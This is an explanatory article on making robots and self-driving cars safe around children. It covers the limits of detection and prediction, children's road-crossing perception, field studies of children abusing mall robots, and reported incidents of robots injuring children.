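# Designing robots and self-driving cars to behave safely around children

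## Why are children hard for robots and self-driving cars to be safe around?

Mobile robots patrol shopping malls, carry plates in restaurants and deliver parcels along pavements, and self-driving cars take passengers through city traffic. Engineers call these machines autonomous agents because they sense their surroundings and choose their own actions. Nearly all the places where they work also have children, who move and behave differently from the adults designers mostly have in mind. Making the machines safe around children is a problem of robotics, road safety and child development.

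Children may turn a robot's safety behavior into a game. For example, a security robot that weighs more than an adult might be patrolling a mall at walking pace when a six-year-old girl who has been trotting beside it runs ahead and stands in its path. The robot stops, but she stays there because making it stop is fun.

The robot may hurt the girl, and she may obstruct or damage the robot. If the robot had been moving a little faster, or a sensor reading had come half a second later, it would have run into her. She can block it for as long as she likes, which researchers call obstruction. She can also break a part of it, or push and climb on it until it tips over, and a heavy robot that falls on a child injures the child too. Children in malls have persistently blocked robots and at times kicked or punched them. Researchers call this robot abuse, though the term doesn't imply that the robot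 suffers. Reducing the risk to the child can increase the risk of obstruction, because a robot that always stops for people is the easiest kind to obstruct. For a car, the danger to the child far outweighs the other risks.

### From detection to movement

Many autonomous agents get from sensor readings to motion in four steps. Detection software finds the people in camera images or laser scans and estimates where each one is. A prediction model then estimates where they will be over the next few seconds, or what they will do next, such as cross or wait. A planner chooses the machine's next action, keeping a safety margin of extra distance, extra time or lower speed in case the prediction is wrong. Finally, motors and brakes carry out the action. *VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026) gives Waymo's robotaxis as an example of this design. Tesla instead trains a network that maps sensor input directly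 to driving commands. The steps are harder to tell apart in such a network, but the car still has to find a child and allow for what the child might do.

A mistake at one stage affects the stages after it. A car at 25 mph covers about 5.6 metres in half a second, so if it detects a child half a second late, even a good planner has about 5.6 metres less in which to respond.

Children are harder to detect than adults partly because they are shorter. A parked car that leaves an adult's head and shoulders in view can hide a six-year-old completely. This is called occlusion, and better software can't prevent it because the car blocks the sensors' line of sight. Detectors also miss children more often than they miss adults.

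The larger difference is in prediction. Many prediction models assume that a person's recent motion will continue smoothly. Pu and colleagues point out that this fails when a pedestrian suddenly stops, turns back or sets off from a standstill. Adults do these things occasionally, but children do them as part of play, as in a game of tag, where the skill is in turning when the other player doesn't expect it. A child may also run simply because another child has run, in which case the cause isn't in the first child's own recent motion.

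Swedler, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads*, analysed US police-reported injuries to pedestrians under 40 between 2016 and 2020. "Dart-outs", in which the pedestrian runs suddenly into the road, accounted for 43% of the injuries to children under 10. The share was 19% at ages 10 to 19, 8% for people in their twenties and 7% for people in their thirties. About 62% of the injuries to children under 10 happened away from intersections, compared with roughly half of the injuries to adults.

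Both groups of children had lower pedestrian injury rates per head of population than the adults. That may only be because young children spend less time near traffic, which the rates don't account for. The records also leave out driveways and car parks. They do show that the typical crash involving a child differs from the typical crash involving an adult. A car that handles adult pedestrians well has had most of its practice with people who walk across the road, but a large share of the danger to young children arises when they run.

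The problem at the planning step is that current driving systems use the same safety margins for all ages, according to Pu and colleagues. Typical designs trigger emergency braking when a collision is less than 1.5 to 2 seconds away, or when the pedestrian is within 10 to 15 metres. The major public driving datasets, including Waymo's, lack age labels, which makes it hard for developers to learn a separate margin for children. This account is based on published research, and the software that companies use may differ.

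Planners also depend on pedestrians to help avoid collisions, though often nobody has written this assumption down. An adult who sees a car coming waits or hurries out of the way, but a child may be less able to do this.

### What children can judge at the kerb

People judge an approaching car partly by how fast its image grows, an effect that psychologists call looming. For a car of width *S* at distance *z*, approaching at speed *v*, the image grows at a rate of roughly

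*growth rate = S × v / z²*

At equal distances, then, the faster car looms more. But a pedestrian who needs *t* seconds to cross has to judge the car that is *t* seconds away, and that car is at distance *z = v × t*. Substituting gives

*growth rate = S / (v × t²)*

When two cars are both five seconds away, the faster one is easier to mistake for a parked car because it is farther off, looks smaller and grows more slowly in view. For a five-second crossing, a car 1.725 metres wide travelling at 20 mph is 45 metres away, and its image widens by about 0.44 degrees per second. At 40 mph, the same car is 89 metres away, and its image widens by only about 0.22 degrees per second.

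Adults can detect an approaching car's image growing by about 0.22 degrees per second when the image also drifts sideways, as it does when the viewer's head moves. Children between 6 and 11 need about 0.34 to 0.36 degrees per second. These thresholds imply that adults can reliably detect an approaching car at speeds up to nearly 40 mph, but children only up to about 25 mph. The thresholds come from laboratory tests in which 111 schoolchildren and 27 adults watched a simulated car for a fifth of a second at a time, so 25 mph is not an exact limit for a real street.

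The same children did much better in the easiest condition, when they looked straight at a car whose image did not drift. They could then detect its approach at more than 50 mph. They did worse when the image drifted or the car was slightly off the centre of their gaze, as happens when a child is walking or watching a friend across the road.

Seeing the car is only half of the task, because the child also has to step out at the right moment. O’Neal, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in perception–action tuning over long time scales*, compared how children and adults do this in a virtual-reality road. The participants were 6, 8, 10, 12 or 14 years old, with a group of adults for comparison. Each made 20 crossings of a single lane, through gaps of two to five seconds between cars travelling at 25 mph. The results appear in the University of Iowa's *New research shows perceptual judgment,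 motor skills not fully developed* (2017):

| Age | Crossings in which a virtual car struck the participant |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | 8% |
| 8 | 6% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 12 | 2% |
| 14 and adults | 0% |

Even the 6-year-olds walked across as fast as the adults, and most of the children chose gaps of about the same size as the adults did. But adults moved off the moment a car had passed, while younger children started late and so had less of the gap left. The 12-year-olds also started late but mostly made up for it by waiting for bigger gaps. Because the virtual traffic never braked, these rates are a poor forecast of real collisions, but they are a fair measure of how much help a child needs from the driver.

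Younger children also rely too much on distance when deciding whether to cross. *Developmental differences across the lifespan in the use of perceptual information* cites earlier work in which pedestrians aged 5 to 12 chose gaps in traffic more by a car's distance than by its speed. In the road-crossing task of *Developing attentional control in naturalistic dynamic road crossing situations*, children under 11 spread their gaze more widely than older participants, looked more at things unrelated to crossing, and accepted shorter gaps. Traffic in that task came from only one direction, so children may catch up at a later age on two-way streets.

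### When the training data is mostly adults

Detection and prediction models learn from recorded examples and work best in situations that resemble them. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes it with two quantities: *p(x)*, how often each kind of input occurs, and *p(y|x)*, the probability of an outcome *y* given the input *x*. In the simplest kind of shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same, so *p(x)* changes and *p(y|x)* does not. This can happen even within one building, as when a cleaning robot and a medicine-delivery robot in the same hospital encounter different distributions.

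As an invented example, suppose a developer records 1,000 pedestrians standing at a kerb, 980 adults and 20 children, and 5% of the adults and 40% of the children step out without pausing. That makes 57 people, 49 adults and 8 children. A model that receives only positions and speeds will learn that a person at the kerb steps out 5.7% of the time, and it will look accurate if the developer tests it on more data of the same kind. Outside a school, where 80 of every 100 people at the kerb are children, the true rate is 33%, but the model still predicts about 6%.

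Adding height as an input would help by letting the model separate the two groups, but its estimate for children would still be uncertain because it would have only 20 children to learn from. By chance, the recording could easily have shown 6 or 10 of them stepping out instead of 8, which would put the estimate at 30% or 50%.

Researchers deliberately create gaps in training data to study their effects. In *Forecasting the Past* (2026), they removed all left turns from a set of recorded trajectories, trained a prediction model on the rest, and used the left turns as the unfamiliar cases in the test. They did the same with right turns and with high speeds. A child darting out is the same kind of missing manoeuvre, though its absence from the data is unintentional.

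Models that predict pedestrian behaviour can also perform worse in a new country. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam and Gangisetty, 2025) used new recordings from Indian streets to test leading models that predict whether a pedestrian will cross. Performance was up to 15% lower than on the standard datasets. Some of that drop may have come from harder scenes, with more occlusion and changing light, so it is probably an upper estimate of the effect of unfamiliar behaviour alone.

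### Random, or just not in the model?

People often call children unpredictable, which can mean two things. Their behaviour may be random, in the sense that nothing observable beforehand would improve a designer's prediction, or it may follow a regular pattern that the designer never built in. If a model receives only positions and speeds, both appear as prediction error and can't be distinguished. A designer with the right data and inputs can add a missed pattern to the model, but can only handle randomness by widening the safety margin, which makes a robot slower and easier to block.

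Much of children's seemingly erratic behaviour at the roadside is regular. For example, a child who judges cars by distance will step out in front of a car 45 metres away whether it is travelling at 20 mph and arrives in 5 seconds, or at 40 mph and arrives in 2.5 seconds. The child's choice gets worse as the car's speed increases, and a designer can plan for that. Children also tend to take their first step late, which is another consistent error.

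Practice removes many of children's crossing errors. In *An Evaluation of Parent and Child Perceptions About Pediatric Pedestrian Safety Skills*, Morgan, Stager and colleagues (2026) trained children aged 7 and 8 on a virtual street until they crossed safely more than 95% of the time over two visits, the standard for adults. The children needed between 10 and 11 half-hour visits on average, and only one failed to reach the standard within 25. About 8% of the 497 children have no recorded number of visits, so the success rate is slightly less certain than it sounds. Purely random errors would not fall this much with training, although some of the gain may come from steadier timing rather than better judgement.

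Children's behaviour also changes with the street. Cloutier, Rafiei and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of Child Pedestrian Rule Compliance at Crosswalks around Parks*, watched 731 children at 17 crossings in Montreal. At signals with a countdown display, 93% of the children finished crossing in time, against 70% at traffic lights with no pedestrian signal. A car's software could take the type of signal into account. Across all the crossings, 59% of the children stopped at the kerb, 36% looked towards the vehicles, and about a third met all of the study's standards for crossing in time, in a straight line, at a steady pace and with attention to traffic. The observers did not score adults, so these figures can't show how much worse children are than adults.

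*Intrinsic group behaviour* (2017) analysed the tracks of people walking in pairs through a shopping mall. Pairs that included a child tended not to walk side by side and kept a large distance between them. They also walked faster as the mall got busier, at least at low to medium crowding, which the researchers had not expected. A robot whose prediction model is based on people slowing down in crowds, or on companions walking side by side, would consistently mispredict how these pairs move.

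Patterns in how children behave as a group are only a limited guide to what one child will do. A designer can learn that children near a playground run into the road more often than adults do, but still cannot tell which child will run or when. Better models reduce the error that only a safety margin can cover, but nobody has measured how small that error can get.

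## What do children do to robots in public, and why?

*How safe are service robots in urban environments?* (Salvini, Ciaravella and colleagues, 2010) is an early field report of people attacking service robots, based on a public demonstration in South Korea. People kicked and slapped robots that had no attendant beside them. Young people in particular were extremely curious about the robots and, quite often, aggressive towards them.

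The researchers called their results preliminary, and "young people" can include teenagers, so the study mostly showed that a problem existed. They thought the problem could seriously hold back the use of robots in cities and make them less safe, and they wanted designers to address it from the start.

They called the behaviour "bullying", meaning improper and violent acts intended to damage a robot or stop it working. An observer applying this definition has to guess at intentions, which is hard with a small child. A Japanese group that later studied children in a mall used a definition that depends less on motive. It covers actions that an observer interprets as infringing on the robot's role or its human-like character, and it appears in Improbable Research's *Little Kids versus (slightly bigger) Robots* (2015).

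The choice of definition affects which acts are counted. A three-year-old who hugs a patrolling robot and won't let go isn't bullying it in Salvini's sense, but she might be abusing it under the Japanese definition, because the robot can't patrol while she is holding it. The company that runs the robot faces the same delay whether a child hugs it or kicks it, but the two children's reasons probably have little in common.

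### Nineteen incidents in an Osaka mall

The most useful counts come from a study in an Osaka shopping mall, published in 2015 by Dražen Brščić, Takayuki Kanda and two colleagues. The study used Robovie 2, a wheeled robot with a head and two arms, which an operator drove by remote control for two hours in each of two areas of the mall. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, Robovie politely asked anyone in its path to step aside, and went the other way if they didn't move. The requests were scripted, so a child who blocked the robot twice heard much the same thing each time.

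Children were far more likely than adults to stop and interact with the robot (35% compared with 4%). Footfall figures can therefore understate children's share of the people a robot will deal with. If one passer-by in five is a child, about 7 children and 3 adults out of every 100 people will stop, so children will make up about two-thirds of those who interact with the robot.

The researchers coded 185 interactions and classed 19 of them, about 10%, as abuse. They distinguished three types:

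- **Persistent obstruction.** Children kept standing in the robot's way after it had asked them to move. Some encircled it and covered its visual sensors, according to Elektor's *Robot Gets New Routines to Escape Bullying Children* (2015).
- **Verbal abuse.** One child called the robot an idiot eight times.
- **Physical violence.** Children hit and kicked the robot, and on a couple of occasions a child struck its head with a bottle.

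The abusive interactions differed from the rest in several ways.

| | Abuse (19 interactions) | No abuse (166 interactions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean duration | 238 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Other children present, on average | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| A parent present | 21% | 55% |

A parent was present in about 4 of the 19 abusive interactions and about 91 of the other 166, so abuse occurred in roughly 4% of interactions with a parent present and 17% of those without one. That is a big difference, but it depends on only about four abusive interactions with a parent present. If a parent had been present in two more of the 19, the figures would have been 6% and 15%.

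It's also unclear how parents may have protected the robot. They may have restrained their children or led them away before anything happened. Children who roam a mall without their parents are probably older and in larger groups than those with parents, so age or group size may explain some of the apparent effect of parents.

The difference in duration needs the most caution. Persistence is part of what makes obstruction count as abuse, so abusive interactions were bound to be longer. A child who stays for four minutes also has six times as long to kick the robot as one who stays for 40 seconds. Still, a robot can easily time how long a child has been there and use that as a warning sign without knowing why duration and abuse are linked. Brščić and colleagues included interaction time in a formula for predicting abuse, which the robot then used to avoid it.

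### From approaching the robot to kicking it

Most children who stop to look at a robot never hit it. Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023), in *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, studied how the others come to do so. They began with nine children who had seriously abused a robot, for instance by kicking and punching it, and followed each one from the first encounter until the child left. They used the Trajectory Equifinality Model, which charts the different routes by which people reach the same outcome.

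From these nine cases they built a four-stage model of escalation: approach, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse. They also identified five social triggers, which are things other people did that seemed to move a child to the next stage.

| Stage the child moves to | What other people are doing |
| --- | --- |
| Approach | Other children are already there |
| Mild abuse | Another child is mildly abusing the robot |
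| Physical abuse | Another child is physically abusing it |
| Severe abuse | Another child joins in, or other people encourage the child |

All nine of these children went on to seriously abuse the robot, so their histories can't show how many others started the same way and then left. The researchers therefore tested the triggers for the first three stages by coding the behaviour of 522 children who came to the area during 12 hours. For the move to serious abuse, they used 40 hours of data containing 363 children who had physically abused the robot. Each of the five triggers correlated with the behaviour it was expected to cause.

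These counts don't give a reliable rate of physical abuse, because the 12 hours and the 40 hours may not have been alike and several children can take part in one interaction. About 44 children an hour came to the area and about nine an hour physically abused the robot, which would make one child in five. That would look very high beside the Osaka count, where only one interaction in ten involved abuse of any kind. Still, the figure of 363 shows that physical abuse was not limited to a few notorious incidents.

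The five correlations have several possible explanations. The most obvious is that children copy each other. But friends also tend to be alike, so two rough children may arrive together and each hit the robot without copying the other. The robot may have just done something funny or got stuck, which would tempt everybody nearby at once. A child who stays longer will also both see more abuse and have more time to commit some.

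A made-up example shows how strong the illusion of copying can be. Suppose a guard stands near the robot half of the time, and each child has a 5% chance of hitting the robot when the guard is there and a 40% chance when the guard is away. The children pay no attention to each other. Someone who records only the hits will still find that the next child hits the robot 36% of the time after one child has hit it, compared with 19% after one child has left it alone.

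A researcher who also recorded when the guard was there could correct for the guard's presence, but not for things nobody recorded, such as which children were friends.

Yamada and colleagues report correlations, which can't establish that children copy how others treat the robot. Copying seems likely, since children copy each other in so much else, but an experiment could test it. For example, an actor could pat the robot at randomly chosen times, and the researchers could compare how the next children to arrive behave. Having the actor kick the robot in front of six-year-olds would be hard to justify, but the patting experiment would still show whether children imitate the last person they saw.

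Whether children are copying each other matters more for stopping an outbreak of hitting than for predicting one. A robot that only has to predict trouble can use the correlation, because one child hitting it is a sign that others may soon do so, whatever the reason. Mall staff who lead away the first child to hit the robot, hoping to stop an outbreak, are relying on the other children to be copying that child. If all the children are hitting the robot because no adult is watching, leading one away will achieve little, although the arrival of a staff member might stop them.

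### What the children said

Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the Osaka observation study, asked children why they abused the robot. Over 13 days, they approached children in the mall who had seriously abused it, including by physical contact, and obtained valid interviews with 23, aged 5 to 9. Most said they had been curious about how the robot would react or had enjoyed what they were doing. Others said somebody else had prompted them.

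According to IEEE Spectrum, 74% of the children described the robot as human-like and 13% as machine-like, which works out to 17 children and 3 children. With a sample this small, the true figure for human-like could be anywhere from about 54% to 87%, but it is still likely that most similar children see the robot as more than a machine.

It is less clear what the children thought the robot experienced. IEEE Spectrum reports that half of them thought their behaviour was "stressful or painful" for it, but the researchers themselves report only that about half believed the robot could perceive what they were doing. A child could believe that the robot perceived the abuse without believing that it felt pain.

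The interviews have the usual weaknesses of self-reports. A stranger was questioning children who had just been hitting something that wasn't theirs, and they may have said they were curious because that was a fairly respectable reason to give. A five-year-old also may not know why he did it.

Even so, curiosity fits well with what happened in the corridor. Just by blocking Robovie, a child could make a large machine say a polite sentence, turn round and leave. But the sentence was the same every time, so a child who wanted to know what else the robot could do soon ran out of polite things to try, and hitting it was one of the few experiments left. This is speculation, since nobody varied the robot's replies in that study, but it would help to explain how children who didn't arrive in a violent mood went from blocking the robot to attacking it.

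### Did the children lack empathy?

Engadget's *Researchers program robot to run from kid bullies* (2015) notes that the interviewers also discussed the connection between bullying and a lack of empathy. If children think a robot resembles a person and hit it anyway, they seem to lack the concern that normally stops people from hitting each other. Kate Darling, who researches robot ethics at the MIT Media Lab, interpreted the results similarly in IEEE Spectrum. She found them consistent with some child-psychology research on cruelty to animals, and suggested that people may learn empathy for other beings as they grow up.

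This interpretation has two problems. Robovie has a head, two eyes and two arms, so "human-like" may only describe its shape. Also, only about half of the children thought it could perceive the abuse. The other half had no reason to feel sorry for it, so their hitting it isn't evidence of how they would treat a creature they believed could feel.

More seriously, the interviews covered only children who had abused the robot. If the children who left it alone would also have called it human-like, that belief doesn't help explain the abuse.

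The circumstances of the abuse are also evidence, though less decisive, against the idea that children abuse robots because they lack empathy. Abuse was about four times as common when no parent was there, and a child's capacity for empathy presumably doesn't change much when a parent walks off. Children with little empathy may behave well only when their parents are present. But then the parent's absence would still be a large part of the explanation, and a designer can do more about supervision than about children's characters.

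An older study partly fills the gap, because it asked children about Robovie without selecting those who had attacked it. *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) reported on 90 children in the United States, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent 15 minutes in a laboratory with the robot, which talked about coral, asked for help moving a ball and played a guessing game. A hidden operator controlled it, but 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that someone at a computer was doing so.

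During the game an experimenter came in and told Robovie that it had to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. The robot objected that this wasn't fair and that it was scared of the dark. The experimenter took it by the arm and put it in the closet anyway. Another experimenter then interviewed the child for 50 minutes.

Of the 90 children, 54% thought it was wrong to have shut Robovie away, and 60% said that it had feelings. Nearly all (98%) would have objected if Robovie had been a person, and none if it had been a broom. The researchers also described an imaginary world without humans, in which aliens crush the robot for recycling, and 79% said that this would be wrong.

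Some of these objections may have little to do with the robot's welfare, since a child can think it wrong to destroy an expensive machine because that is wasteful. Kahn and colleagues therefore also applied a stricter test to the closet question. To pass, a child had to call the act wrong, say it would be wrong even in a country where people did it all the time, and justify this by fairness or harm. On that test, 31% of the children objected morally when the question was about the robot, and 74% when it was about a person.

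It seems common for children to regard Robovie as having feelings, including children who haven't harmed it. That weakens the argument from the mall study, because the belief that a robot is human-like can't be what sets the abusers apart if most other children share it.

No more than 4% of the children said anything while the experimenter was putting Robovie in the closet, and one of the recorded remarks was "Woah!" More than half said soon afterwards that this was wrong, but they had sat through it, as children often do when an adult is in charge. If so many children can disapprove of what is happening to a robot and do nothing, a child in a noisy group could plausibly feel some sympathy for a robot and still hit it.

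At ages 9 and 12, 57% and 70% of the children objected to the closet, but at 15 only 37% did. Belief that the robot had feelings was also less common at 15, at 43%, compared with 67% at 9 and 70% at 12. These results fit poorly with the idea that children develop more empathy for robots as they get older. Teenagers may feel as much empathy as younger children but be less inclined to think that a robot has feelings to empathise with. The study had no one under 9, and the children in the Osaka interviews were between 5 and 9, so the two groups barely overlap.

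Kahn and colleagues thought it unlikely that the children were only playing along, as people do with a character in a play, though some researchers would raise that objection. One reason was that the children kept to their views through a long interview in which the experimenter sometimes challenged them. Another was an experiment by Rachel Severson, a member of the team, with children aged 7 and 10 and a robot dinosaur called Pleo. When Severson asked whether they had to pretend that an object could feel, children said they were pretending about a stuffed dog, but those who credited Pleo with social or moral qualities said they weren't pretending about the robot. This makes it less likely that the children in the mall, who were about the same age, called the robot human-like only as part of a game.

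The laboratory and the mall were very different settings, however. In the laboratory, each child met Robovie alone, talked with it and usually hugged it before hearing it plead. In the mall, children came across it in a corridor, as an unfamiliar robot that kept asking people to move.

The pleading may matter a good deal. Darling describes an informal test in which the makers of the radio programme Radiolab asked children to hold things upside down. The children held a Barbie doll for a long time but quickly let go of a live hamster. They also held a Furby, a toy robot that protests loudly when it is upside down, and worried that they were hurting it even though they knew it was a toy. The test proves very little, but it suggests that a machine's reactions can bring out concern that its appearance alone does not. Researchers have since tried giving a robot angry responses to abuse.

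A lack of empathy is one of the weaker explanations. Nobody measured empathy, and children who hadn't attacked Robovie held much the same beliefs about the robot as those who had. Curiosity, the company of other children and the absence of adults explain more, and each has at least some direct evidence.

### Streets, stations and a church

More recent field studies report much less abuse by children, but most were not designed to look for it, and some must have involved few children.

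For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week at each of two sites in Seoul, walking beside knee-high food delivery robots. Children who passed in mid-afternoon on their way home from school waved at the robots, and their guardians suggested taking pictures. Pedestrians whose ages the researchers don't give did most of the tampering they describe, such as fiddling with the antennas or opening the lid of a food compartment while the robot waited outside a restaurant. Office workers returning from lunch sometimes patted the robots.

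One possible reason for the good behaviour is that the robots were no longer new. They had been working at both sites for more than a year, and the researchers chose the sites partly for that reason. If children often abuse robots because they are curious how the robots will react, abuse should fall as the neighbourhood's children find out what the robot does. But the timing and supervision could also explain the good behaviour. The robots worked from 9 to 4 on weekdays, when most children are at school for most of the day, and at one of the sites an employee of the robot company watched from a distance. Researchers would need a count of children before and after that first year to tell these explanations apart.

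In *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, Bu, Fischer and Ju (2025) studied two moving rubbish bins in a New York plaza. Hidden operators drove the bins for about ten hours in total on weekday afternoons in 2022, and the researchers identified 274 interactions. They don't analyse children as a group. Two "girls" of unstated age at a café table wave one of the bins over, ask it whether they can throw something in and thank it as it leaves. In the one violent encounter the researchers describe in detail, a man demands to know who is responsible for the robots, then pulls one of them over.

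Some passers-by in the plaza deliberately blocked a robotic bin's camera to see how it would respond. The children in Osaka had similarly covered Robovie's sensors. When a child does this to a security robot, it is recorded as obstruction, but the New York researchers treated it as one way people learn what an unfamiliar machine can do.

In the same study, a woman who had already used one of the bins noticed a girl watching it in some confusion. The woman asked the bin aloud whether she could put her rubbish in, took its movement for a yes, and thanked it. Bu and colleagues interpret this as a demonstration for the girl's benefit, although the woman and girl never spoke to each other. If children learn mild abuse by watching others, as the escalation model suggests, they can presumably learn good manners the same way.

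*Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) describes how visitors to a British church treated a talking robotic head over three days. Many children and adults touched its face and head, even though there was a plinth in the way. Pushing the head can damage the motors that hold it in position, but the researchers stepped in only once, when somebody tried to roll it. One visitor, from a group whose ages aren't stated, called the robot "a whore" after it ended an increasingly off-topic conversation. The evidence is one roaming observer's field notes, without video, so it can't show how common any of this behavior is. It does show that people, including adults, can damage a robot without meaning to.

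Children are even less central to the research on transport hubs. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed six hours of cleaning robots at work in a large European airport to study how the robots disrupt the movement of passengers and staff. They mention an early report of children discovering they could play with a robot's sensors. They also cite an earlier study of how people in a train station noticed a large cleaning robot and got out of its way. Airports and train stations seem unlikely to produce many cases like Osaka's, because travellers are mostly passing through and children with a train to catch rarely have four minutes to spend with a robot.

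### One group, one robot, one country

Kanda is an author of the Osaka observation study, the interviews, the escalation study and the closet study. The observation study and the interviews come from the same work in the same mall, according to IEEE Spectrum, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from two separate teams. The American laboratory study also used Robovie, which two of its researchers had helped to develop. These overlaps are no reason to doubt what the researchers observed, but almost every available figure on children's abuse of robots depends on how one robot looked and what it said.

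How children treat robots may also depend on the country. How often six-year-olds walk around a mall without a parent varies widely from place to place, and in Osaka a parent's absence was one of the clearest signs of trouble. The main independent evidence that young people elsewhere behave similarly comes from South Korea, where people kicked robots, but Salvini and colleagues' account gives no rate to compare with the Japanese ones.

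Other teams have probably seen more than they have published. Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026), who have 42 years of combined experience with public robot deployments, write in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* that many of the difficulties go undocumented because journals give researchers little reason to submit negative results. A team whose robot was surrounded by children may only mention it informally at a conference.

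That would make abuse look rarer than it is, but press coverage has the opposite effect, because videos of children punching a robot get reported internationally and uneventful weeks don't. Nobody knows which effect is larger. A developer who wants the rate of abuse for a new robot in a new place will have to count incidents themselves, preferably at weekends and after school.

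## How do robots injure children?

Researchers have counted children's actions toward robots, but nobody keeps a comparable count of the injuries robots cause children. The evidence consists of news reports, a court ruling and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. None of these sources gives injuries per hour of operation, so parents can't use them to judge how dangerous a mall robot is, though designers can sometimes learn from them which part of the machine failed.

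Five cases involve quite different kinds of robot, not counting cars such as the robotaxi that hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026.

| Incident | What controlled the motion | Injury |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security robot in a Californian mall, July 2016 | Autonomous patrol | Swollen foot |
| Chess robot in Moscow, July 2022 | A chess program and an automatic arm | Broken finger |
| Delivery robot in a Chaozhou restaurant, March 2024 | Presumably autonomous | Cut above the left eye |
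| Humanoid robot at a Xinjiang amusement park, June 2026 | A programmed routine, possibly with an operator | Blow to the abdomen, not serious |
| Robot dog outside a Wuhan shop, June 2026 | Another child with a remote control, according to the family | Injured forehead |

### The kick in Xinjiang

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot was performing martial arts for a crowd in Xinjiang, in north-western China. A kindergarten boy leaned in close during a spinning kick, and the robot's foot hit him in the abdomen, according to Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*. He clutched his stomach and crouched down. NDTV, citing Shanghai Daily, reports that he was not seriously injured.

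The robot was probably a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* records that the robot was moving near children without clear barriers, and that the cause of the kick was not established.

The robot was most likely playing back a sequence of moves that operators had programmed in advance, as is usual in shows of this kind. It has to sense its own joints and tilt to stay upright on one leg, but it can play back a kick without sensing the audience. The G1 has a depth camera and a laser scanner, though it isn't known whether the show's software used them. If it didn't, the robot had no detection, prediction or planning that took people into account, and its foot would have followed the same path whether or not the boy was there.

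The boy's parents said that staff were steering the robot, according to RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026). RT is a Russian state outlet, and the claim comes only from the parents. The claim could be true even if the kick was programmed, because an operator may only need to press a button to start a move. In that case, the operator started a spinning kick while children were within reach.

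*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) says in a subheading that engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended", but it names no engineers and gives no support for this. The description may still be right in a narrow sense, because a robot that accurately plays back a kick is doing what its programmers wanted, even though it will hurt anybody standing there.

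Zwiezen (2026) reports in *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event* that the mother complained staff were "slow to react". The performance stopped, but the news coverage mentions no later change to the robot or to the audience's distance from it. Lim also describes a G1 that injured a child in March when it swung its arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi. A rope a few metres from the robot would probably have prevented both injuries and cost far less than better software.

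### When another child is steering

The robot dog in Wuhan hit a two-year-old girl outside a robot shop. According to her family's account in People's Daily's *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (2026), another child was operating the robot, and it suddenly ran into the girl when she squatted down to play with it. The family also said that staff gave no warning.

A shop assistant didn't know exactly what had happened, but said that staff usually stand beside any child who is driving and tell children to keep their distance. The shop planned to put up a fence and mark out a separate area for trying the robots.

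In this case, the child with the remote control, rather than a software planner, decided how the robot moved. That child may have pressed the wrong button, failed to see a squatting toddler, or steered at her for fun. It isn't known whether the robot could detect obstacles by itself or, if it could, whether that function was on.

A robot's obstacle sensors can be off without anybody intending it. At a technology fair in Shenzhen in 2016, a robot drove into a glass stand, and the broken glass cut a visitor's ankle. People's Daily reports that a member of staff had pressed forward instead of reverse. According to the manufacturer, the robot's open face cover had switched off its obstacle sensors, and the employee didn't press stop in time.

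Even adults make this sort of mistake, so a company that lets children drive its robots should expect it to happen often. The robot's obstacle sensors should be able to override the remote control, and ordinary handling, such as opening a cover, should not disable them while the robot can still move.

### A mall patrol and a restaurant round

The Californian robot, a K5 made by Knightscope, collided with a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center. It stood about 1.5 metres tall and weighed about 136 kg, roughly 12 times as much as the boy. His parents told reporters that the robot hit his head, knocked him face down and ran over his foot without stopping. Knightscope said that the robot had veered left to avoid him, that he ran backwards into its front corner, and that it stopped.

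If the company was right, the robot detected the boy but failed in prediction and planning when it chose to pass him on the side he then moved to. If the parents were right, the robot may never have detected him, or may have lost track of him once he was close to its base. The news reports contain no sensor data that would show which account is right.

Knightscope said that the robot's sensors had registered no vibration alert and that its motors had not shown the fault that hitting an obstacle would cause. This may mean that the contact was slight, or that an 11-kilogram child is too light to set off an alarm designed for heavier obstacles. In the second case, the robot couldn't tell that it had hit a toddler.

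The mall took its robots off patrol after the collision. The reports from the time don't describe any specific change to the software.

Even less is known about the delivery robot that knocked over a child in a restaurant in Chaozhou, a city in the southern province of Guangdong. The child, not yet four, was running at the time. People's Daily doesn't report the robot's speed, whether it detected the child or whether it braked. Without those facts, nobody can tell whether the robot was faulty or the child appeared too late for any robot to stop.

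### A chess robot and an early move

At a chess tournament in Moscow in July 2022, a chess-playing robot arm pinned a seven-year-old boy's finger against the board. The arm had just taken one of his pieces, and he reached in to make his move before it had finished its turn. Adults needed several seconds to free him.

Officials of the Russian and Moscow chess federations said that the boy had hurried and that players had to give the robot time to complete its move. This makes a child's safety depend on his following a rule of the game, but a keen seven-year-old is very likely to reply quickly.

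The robot had to locate the pieces, but it is unclear from news reports whether it could also detect a hand. If it could, it didn't stop in time. A light beam along the edge of the board, like those that stop factory machines, would have been enough to stop it in time.

The arm also had far more strength than it needed. A chess piece weighs less than 100 grams, so the designers could have limited the arm to a few newtons of downward force, about the weight of a full mug, and it could still have moved the pieces. The boy finished the tournament with his finger in a cast. The president of the Moscow federation said the suppliers would have to think about better protection, but the reports don't describe what they changed.

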